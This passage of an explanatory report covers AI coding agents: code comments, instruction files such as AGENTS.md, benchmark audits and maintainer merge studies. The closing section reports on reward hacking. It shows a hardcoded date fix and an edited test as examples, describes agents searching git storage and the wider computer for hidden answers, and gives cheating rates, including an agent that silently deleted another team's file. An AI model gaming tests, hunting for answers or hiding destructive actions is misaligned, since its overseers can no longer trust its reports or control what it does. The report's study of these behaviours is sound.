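Someone wrote this last comment before the site switched payment companies, and nobody updated it when the 10 became 11. The outdated comment makes the wrong fix look safe. The agent may repeat the comment's reason in its closing message, and a reviewer could believe it. A careful agent would notice that the comment doesn't match the code and check the project's history, which would show that the 11 is newer.

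### Experiments on comments

These outcomes are predictions, but experiments on simpler tasks are consistent with them. Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, trained two small models to repair Java functions, with and without comments. With comments in both training and testing, the share of fixes identical to the developer's rose from 3.3% to 9.8% for one model and from 5.6% to 12.8% for the other. Comments on how a function works had the most influence. But another model wrote the comments from the corrected code, so some may have revealed the fix. The researchers didn't use the faulty code because comments based on it could have described the bug as intended behaviour.

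A comment has to be correct to help. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, took comments that strong models had written while solving programming problems and placed them at the start of weaker models' answers. Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' success rate by 17 percentage points on average. When the researchers changed one step or the method's name in each block of comments, keeping its length and tone, the gain disappeared for all four weaker models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, solved 54% of the problems without comments, 71% with correct ones and 48% with the altered ones. Comments written for a different problem lowered the success rate by 21 points on average.

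Wrong comments can also mislead a model about code it can see. In another part of CodeCrash, Lam and colleagues added comments that contradicted the programs, and accuracy fell by about 13 points on average. GPT-4o lost 10 points on one set of programs and 19 on the other. Letting the models reason step by step made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

All three experiments used small or older models on isolated pieces of code, and the models couldn't run anything. A current agent can run a function and see that a comment is wrong, but it can't test the claim about the payment company that way, because nothing in the repository shows how quickly the company confirms payments.

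### Who reads comments now?

Programmers have traditionally written comments for the next person to work on the code. Now the reader may be an agent, and often the writer is too. A model also reads its own comments while it writes, because each line it produces becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

Developers often complain that agents write too many comments. An agent might put "convert to the venue's time zone" above a line that plainly does that, or "fixed the wrong date for New Zealand", which belongs in the project's history. Such comments lengthen the diff and give the team more text to maintain. For agents, they mostly add tokens to read. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code and concluded that comments didn't account for the difference in agents' effort.

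Models don't seem to need heavy commenting to write good code. Pan and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 81% of a set of programming problems. Comments made up 0.1% of one model's output and 71.4% of the other's. A model that comments heavily might still do worse if it commented less. When the researchers instructed models to write more or fewer comments, the models did so, but the same instruction helped some and hurt others. A sensible compromise is to let the agent comment as it works, then have it delete comments that only repeat the code before it submits the change.

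### When documents go out of date

An outdated instruction file is more dangerous than an outdated comment because the model receives it as an instruction. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the file, which broke the original tests in 17 cases.

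Adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file that told the agent to follow the code when the file and the code disagree raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4% to 91%. That is the right rule when the file is old, but it could backfire when a team has just adopted a new convention and most of the code still uses the old one. The team then relies on the written rule to bring about the change. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested agents on projects where all the existing code went against what the team wanted. The agents succeeded in 59 of 60 trials with a written rule that took priority over the code, in 38 with only a code example and in none without guidance. A team making such a change should state in the file which convention is new.

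Deleting an outdated coding standard is better than leaving it in place if nobody has time to correct it. In Mohammadi's experiments, agents chose the better coding practice every time when given a correct standard, 33% of the time when given no standard, and never when given a bad one.

Deleting outdated lines works less well when they give commands or file locations. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and ran agents 732 times with each line left alone, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check after fixing the bug ran no tests, and because it had shortened the output, the failure looked like a success. It recovered and fixed the bug every time, but used about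 two extra tool calls per run. Correcting the line saved Sonnet tool calls, but removing it did not, because Sonnet then had to work out the command itself.

No agent in any of the 732 runs repaired the instruction file, so the next session would have had the same problem. Agents also tend not to update other documents. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 63% of 29,669 pull requests by agents changed code without changing any documentation file. Many of those changes may not have needed a documentation update, and the study has no comparable figure for pull requests by people. Its data end in August 2025.

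Instruction files also tend to grow too long, because people keep adding lines and rarely remove any. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that the files in 1,867 repositories more than tripled in length over their lifetimes. Chakrabarti suggests that people are afraid to delete a line when nobody remembers why it is there, and tested this by having models maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds. The instructions grew to about three times the necessary length without notes on the reason for each line, but with notes they ended within 2% of that length and worked equally well. In a CLAUDE.md file, such notes can go in hidden comments, which take up no space in the context window because Claude Code strips them out before loading the file.

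The simplest way to keep documentation accurate is to update it in the same pull request as the code, and a team can require this in its instruction file. Someone still has to check the updates. *LLMCup* (2025) describes a case where, after two automatic updates, a comment still described a list of names although the function now returned true or false.

Where possible, a test is safer than a comment alone. For the payment hold, the team could write a test that confirms a payment after ten and a half minutes and checks that the court is still reserved. If an agent changes the 11 to 10, that test fails, even if the comment above the function is out of date.

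## Do instruction files make agents' work better?

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md load in every session, so a single line can improve every change or needlessly add to its cost. Experiments in 2026 mostly found that the files have little effect on how often agents solve a task. But agents follow many of the rules in them, so the files are most useful for telling an agent things it can't work out from the code.

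### What the files contain

Anthropic suggests using CLAUDE.md for coding standards, workflows and the project's architecture. Claude Code's /init command looks through the repository and writes a first version, and Anthropic advises developers to add instructions that Claude wouldn't discover by itself. Each line should be specific enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

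Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories on GitHub. About 26% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder, and the median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, 53% of the statements were rules and 30% described the project. Almost three-quarters of the projects had rules on code conventions, and about half told the agent to check its work before declaring it finished. The topic figures are rough because models assigned the topics, and a human reviewer agreed with them only about half the time.

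Many rules start as corrections. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of developers had changed their rules to correct an AI error, most often by adding a prohibition. Developers usually don't record the reason for a rule. In Zarzycki's census, 74% of instructions came without one.

### Do agents solve more tasks?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar gave agents two sets of tasks. The first had 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so each agent generated its own with the command its maker recommends. The second had 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had already added instruction files. For this set, the researchers compared agents using the developers' file,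 a generated file and no file.

The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with both GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. An agent succeeded if its code passed tests the agent hadn't seen.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Chance could explain any of these changes, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files increased the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, while developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

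The agents did respond to the files. When a file mentioned uv, a program that installs Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, versus less than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Agents with instruction files also ran more tests and read more files. This extra work cost money, but the agents didn't solve more tasks.

Overviews of the repository didn't help. The commands that generate instruction files in Codex and Qwen Code ask for one, while Claude Code's command asks only for a high-level overview and warns against listing parts that are easy to find. Neither generated nor developer-written files meaningfully reduced the number of steps an agent took to reach a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, partly because it searched for that file and reread it even though the text was already in its context window.

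*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether it matters how the agent receives the information. The tasks came from merged pull requests in three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of them, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, which gave 288 usable runs. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

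| Information given | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md, always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| A folder of documents to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For two of the projects, the folder held roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md, but the extra material didn't raise the success rate.

Khatri also examined the near misses, in which the code failed one to four tests. One task required the agent to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Khatri concluded that such failures came from a lack of programming skill, not from missing facts about the project. But the instruction files were general guides to style and architecture, so a file with a fact the task depended on might have done better.

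In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did find a large gain, with rules raising the success rate by 13.8 percentage points. They used a subset of SWE-bench tasks chosen to show differences, so the gain would probably be smaller across the whole benchmark. Randomly chosen rules helped as much as rules chosen by experts, which suggests that the gain didn't come from knowledge of the project. The rules that helped by themselves were all prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code (reorganising it without changing what it does), while the rules that hurt were all positive instructions, such as following the code style.

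### What "no significant difference" means

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the files have no effect. A significance test checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference, and in a small study it often could, even if the files help a lot. For example, if an experiment measures a gain of 2 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −20 to +24, the gain isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a true gain of 20 points.

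An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researcher picks a limit, say 10 points in either direction, and sees whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. If the interval runs from −5 to +9, the researcher can say that any effect is probably smaller than 10 points. An interval from −20 to +24 is too wide to support that conclusion.

Khatri used this method to put the effect of the files at under 10 points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex. These limits are uncertain. On most tasks the agent either passed every time or failed every time, whatever information it had, so there was little room for the files to make a difference. In Khatri's simulations, a study of 17 tasks detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore calls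 the limits descriptive. Neither Khatri's results nor those of Gloaguen and colleagues rule out a 5-point gain in success from developers' own files, which would be enough to make a file well worth writing.

### Why the results seem to conflict

One experiment found that the files save time. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 merged pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 seconds to 70 and the median number of output tokens by 17%.

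Lulla and colleagues' results conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found partly because the two studies measured different things. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, the median total number of tokens, most of which the model reads rather than writes, barely changed. Their tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines in five files. They checked 50 results by hand to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't test whether the code was correct, so the faster runs may have been better or worse than the slower ones.

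Lulla and colleagues suggest that the files save time by describing the project's structure, so the agent has less to explore. Gloaguen and colleagues' step counts are evidence against that. A warning about a slow command may be more useful. One project in Khatri's study, opshin, has an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from only five tasks, though, and Codex didn't get faster.

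Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they used different agents. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too. But the choice of tasks affects which agent can show a benefit. On six of the 15 tasks that both agents tried in Khatri's study, one agent had mixed results while the other always passed or always failed.

The value of a file also depends on what else the agent can read. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had models write AGENTS.md files for five small Python libraries, using all 31 combinations of five kinds of content. Agents then rebuilt each library from scratch with one of these files as their only source of information. About 13% of the libraries rebuilt with GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests, and none of those rebuilt with Gemma 4 did.

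GPT-5.4 did best with files that included steps for rebuilding the library, and 16% of the libraries passed every test. The figure was 12.5% for files with testing information and 7.5% for files with an overview. Each percentage is out of 80 libraries, so the top two differ by only three libraries, and the researchers ran each combination once. Files with more kinds of content weren't reliably better. The experiment is weak evidence about everyday work, where the agent can read the existing code.

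Most of these experiments also don't test whether the agent followed the project's own rules. Suppose the tennis site's instruction file forbids adding new packages without approval. An agent that adds one anyway can still pass every test, so the experiment would count a success whether or not the file had any influence. For the new tasks in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, the researchers asked for tests that any working solution would pass, which rules out checks on house style. They also had a model rewrite each issue as a detailed description, so the instruction file had less to add than it would for a vague request.

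### Do agents obey the rules?

Defenders of instruction files can therefore reply that passing tests is the wrong measure. A team writes "use uv" or "don't edit the generated files" because it would reject some changes that pass the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues partly agree, concluding that the files are useful for telling an agent about practices it wouldn't expect.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a system that gives agents a project's norms. Across 121 tasks, the system raised compliance with those norms by 7% to 11% relative to agents without it, for all three models. Compliance also rose for norms that the task description didn't mention.

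In real projects, agents follow instruction files unevenly. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files with the commits (saved changes) that agents made while those files were in force. Of the 2,053 rules the researchers could check, agents followed 54% in every relevant commit and 37% in none. Average compliance was 64% for rules about how to write the code and 49% for rules about testing.

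These figures are imprecise. A quarter of the rules had only one relevant commit, and a model wrote the scripts that checked them. When a researcher inspected 94 of the scripts, only 71% correctly tested the rule. Some required the exact example in the file, and others counted a rule as followed whenever they found no violation. Voria and colleagues also couldn't tell whether an agent had obeyed a rule or would have done the same thing without it.

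Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, dealt with that problem by separating out rules that go against what models do by default. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across instruction files, user requests and other parts of the prompt. The models followed 72% to 86% of the rules they had an opportunity to follow, and 66% to 79% of those that went against their defaults. Another model did most of the scoring. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, is no longer among the newest models.

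Small failure rates compound across rules, as they do across the steps of a long run. If its failures are independent, an agent that follows each of ten rules 86% of the time will follow all ten only about 22% of the time.

Adding rules may also make each one less effective. Anthropic gives lower adherence as one reason to keep a file under 200 lines. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The file told the agent to start every function with a particular comment, and the rest of the file varied. Length made no detectable difference to compliance between 25 and 500 lines, and the data were at least ten times more likely if length had no effect than if it had one. McMillan also detected no effect from moving the rule within the file or contradicting it in another file. The odds of compliance did tend to fall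 as a session went on, by about 5.6% for each additional function the agent wrote.

But McMillan scored only one easy rule. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) estimated how many rules a model can be given before it executes them correctly only half the time. The estimates ranged from 10 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 36 for GPT-4o mini. These are small models and the tasks weren't coding, so the limits for a current agent may be much higher. A long file is probably less of a problem than many rules that all apply to the same change.

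Agents follow rules more reliably when automatic checks enforce them than when the rules are only written down. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) turned rules from instruction files into checks that run while the agent works. For example, one check blocks the command "npm run compile", which VS Code's instruction file forbids, and gives the agent an alternative. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, compliance was 67% with the rules only in the prompt and 88% with the checks, and agents solved the tasks about as well either way.

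In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents given only written guidelines did worse than agents given no guidelines in several categories of misbehaviour. Narrower tools helped, such as one that edits a single function and can't overwrite the rest of the file.

### A short file that the evidence supports

For the tennis site, the evidence supports a file like this:

```text
AGENTS.md

- Install packages with uv, not pip.
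- The full test suite takes 25 minutes. While you work, run only
  the tests for the code you changed, for example:
  uv run pytest tests/test_dates.py
- If it rains, refund the booking in full.
- Do not refactor code that the task does not involve.
```

- The line about uv names a specific tool that the agent might not choose by itself. Agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* followed lines like this.
- The warning about the test suite is based on Khatri's results for opshin. The evidence is thin, but the line is cheap to include, and continuous integration will still run every test on the pull request.
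- The refund rule is the kind of fact that agents in the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues couldn't do without.
- The line on refactoring is the kind of prohibition that helped in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Unless the team is changing a convention, the developer's personal instruction file could also include the sentence that Xu and Wu tested, which asks the agent to follow existing code over outdated documentation and to report each conflict it finds. Codex mentioned conflicts in only 2 of 80 runs without the sentence, but Codex and Claude Code reported them in all 160 runs with it.

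The file has no overview of the repository, because the agent can read the code. It also has no general advice to write clean code or follow the style. A formatting program can enforce indentation and spacing, so the agent doesn't have to remember them.

It also has no rule against deleting live booking records. Even the best model in *Harness-IF* broke about one rule in seven, which is far too often when a mistake could delete every customer's booking. Rather than rely on a rule, the team should run the agent without the password to the live database.

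## Is code that passes its tests good enough to merge?

Most of the experiments on instruction files counted a task as solved when the agent's code passed a set of tests. Coding benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, mostly work the same way. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change also wants the code to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated parts alone. METR showed maintainers changes by agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed a benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A newer benchmark is meant to measure what maintainers object to, and the best model in its October 2026 results scored 45.5%.

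### How hidden tests grade a change

SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024, and for the next year and a half AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched a model. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a real issue that somebody has already fixed with a pull request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

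The agent never sees the tests that decide its score. They come in two groups:

- tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed
- regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it, to show that the change broke nothing else.

A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, so a score of 80% means 400 solved problems.

If the date fix on the tennis site were a benchmark problem, a hidden test would create the Auckland booking and check that its date is 4 March, and regression tests might check that London bookings still show the right date. An agent that pasted its own table of time zones into the booking page could pass all these tests. A maintainer would probably send that change back, because the site already stores each court's time zone and someone would have to keep the new table up to date.

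Tests can also fail good code, because they were written to check one particular pull request, and another developer might have fixed the same issue differently.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and kept 500. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

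OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem without using that name fails with an import error.

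In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a model had struggled with. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% had hardly any room left for honest improvement.

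A model could pass the tests because it had already seen the answers. The projects and their fixes are public, so they are likely training material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

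OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, gave details of the description and the fix. All the models OpenAI tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. A rising score could therefore reflect more memorization as well as better programming.

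OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, which was that 200 were broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

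Some of those tasks had the same flaws as tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and some had prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and it's hard to know what those passes show about its ability.

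### What happened when maintainers reviewed the code

These audits checked whether the tests measure correctness properly. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether correct code is good enough to merge. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

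The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by agents and 47 written by people for the same projects. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change. For each one, they said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

The agents ran on five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, most of them without review. To check this approach, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

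#### Adjusting for fussy reviewers

The maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. Reviewers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so it would be unfair to expect them to accept 100% of agents' changes.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the issues:

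34% ÷ 68% = 50%

The model had half as many changes accepted as the people did. The test scores don't need adjusting for human performance, because the human changes passed all the tests.

After the adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, so their adjusted merge rate was about 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

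The adjustment isn't perfect. Some maintainers may have recognised human changes that were already part of their project, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse than they are. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since the agents' instructions hadn't called for proper ones. That favours the agents, because in a real review maintainers often send back changes that lack tests.

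METR also tried a softer standard, counting a change as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes reached that level. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so the result doesn't depend on a few maintainers being strict about the final details.

#### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change that had passed the tests:

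- Code quality: the code was wordy, say, or ignored the project's standards.
- Damage elsewhere: the change fixed the issue but broke other code.
- Core functionality: the change didn't properly solve the issue.

Only the complaints about quality concern code that works. The other complaints are about faults that the tests missed, so incomplete tests are part of the reason code can pass and still not be good enough to merge.

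The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't solve the problem. On many issues where earlier changes had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's changes failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 did clearly worse on quality than the Claude models of its time.

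#### What METR's result doesn't cover

METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. An agent may need only a minute to act on a one-sentence comment like "use the existing function."

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and later models may do better or worse. The issues were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, so the study is weak evidence about large features. The maintainers had no continuous integration results, only METR's assurance that the changes had passed an automatic grader.

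The size of the gap is much clearer than whether it is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it to the models of late 2026.

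The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, and merge rates in live projects depend on other things, such as whether anyone has time to review the change.

### A benchmark built around merging

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark in June 2026 that judges code by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The 150 task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines, such as those in an AGENTS.md file, and has to work out the rest from the code.

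Each maintainer listed their criteria for merging a change, such as the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the agent touched unrelated code. Some criteria are blocking, meaning the maintainer would reject a change for failing that one alone. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

The date fix shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose the maintainer's blocking criteria are that Auckland bookings show the right date and that London bookings still do. The other criteria are worth ten points:

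| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses the time zone the site already stores | 5 |
| Adds a test that fails on the old code | 3 |
| Leaves unrelated code alone | 2 |

An agent scores 70% if it meets the blocking criteria but leaves out the test, and zero if it breaks the London dates, even if it earns all ten points. FrontierCode runs each model five times on a task and averages the results, so three runs at 70% and two at zero would give 42%.

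An agent's average score can be lower than the share of its runs that meet every blocking criterion. In this example, the agent met them all in 60% of its runs but scored 42%. The average can't be higher than that share, because no run can score more than 100%. A score of 45% therefore means that at least 45% of the changes, and possibly many more, had no faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge them.

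In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results on FrontierCode, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A FrontierCode score therefore means little without the version and the set of tasks.

#### What changed in version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the benchmark harder. Its tasks come from 55% more projects, include security fixes and speed improvements, and have 43% more blocking criteria. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger.

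The table shows Cognition's October scores, with each model at its best setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
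| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The best and worst of these models were 11 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0. The two leaders lost about 10 points each, while most of the others lost more than 20. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter standards, but because Cognition changed both together, the scores can't show which change caused the drop.

Human contributors might not score 100% on FrontierCode either, which matters when judging the top score of 45.5%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviewers often found cases that those original changes had overlooked. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes. A human baseline like METR's would make FrontierCode easier to interpret.

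Another reason for some caution is that Cognition chose the tasks and grading rules and also sells an agent. It gains if customers come to value the qualities its agent is good at. The criteria come from maintainers with their own reputations to protect, which reduces this concern. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a profile by the independent research group Epoch AI, still labels that version "Not enough info".

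#### Thoroughness, or the bug next door

Many of the new criteria in version 2.0 concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that nobody stated but that an agent could be expected to infer from the request and the code. For example, a bug that the request describes in one place may also exist in a sibling path, a separate piece of code that does a similar job.

The tennis site's reminder emails are such a sibling. The request was "Bookings in New Zealand show the wrong date", but the agent fixed only the function behind the booking page. The emails use this one:

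```python
emails/reminders.py
  def reminder_text(booking):
      day = booking.starts_at.strftime("%d %B")
      return f"Your court is booked for {day}."
```

It has the same bug, and a test of the booking page can't catch it. A thorough agent would search for other places that print "starts_at" and fix them all, or at least mention them in its closing message.

This is close to something OpenAI counted as a defect, since the sympy tests also checked for fixes that the description left out. But a competent developer could not have known about those fixes, because nothing in the sympy description hints at the two other issues, whereas "show the wrong date" plainly applies to an email that shows the wrong date. Many cases fall in between, and their scores depend on what one maintainer considers obvious.

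Short requests at work commonly leave out requirements that the requester would have stated if they had remembered them. For example, someone who asks for a new date format may forget that emails show dates too. A developer can avoid an argument about what the request covered by adding "check everywhere we show a date" to it.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test without making any real attempt at the problem. Here is a version of the date fix that does this:

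```python
def booking_date(booking):
    if booking.venue.name == "Auckland":
        return "04 March 2026"
    return booking.starts_at.strftime("%d %B %Y")
```

The project's test creates an Auckland booking and expects "04 March 2026", so the test passes, but every other Auckland booking now shows 4 March too. Programmers call this special-casing or hardcoding the answer. The agent could also leave the function alone and edit the test to expect 3 March.

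Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, because the agent earns the reward for success without succeeding. It can happen even when the agent understands what users want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, although the same models, when asked, showed that they knew users wouldn't want this.

Training is a likely cause. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. If the score depends on passing tests, the model can learn to take any available shortcut to passing them. Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that current models picked up the habit this way. Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer had been carefully removed. Nearly every model searched for it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems.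 They looked in the project's history for the official fix, then in git's internal storage, then across the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

#### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates vary widely with the model and the task. Some of the highest come from problems with no honest solution, which researchers use to test whether a model will admit it can't solve them. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's test report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for that model and 45% for Claude Opus 4.6.

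Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published rates for 20 models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios, each with variants that the agent attempts five times. The table adds figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

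| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

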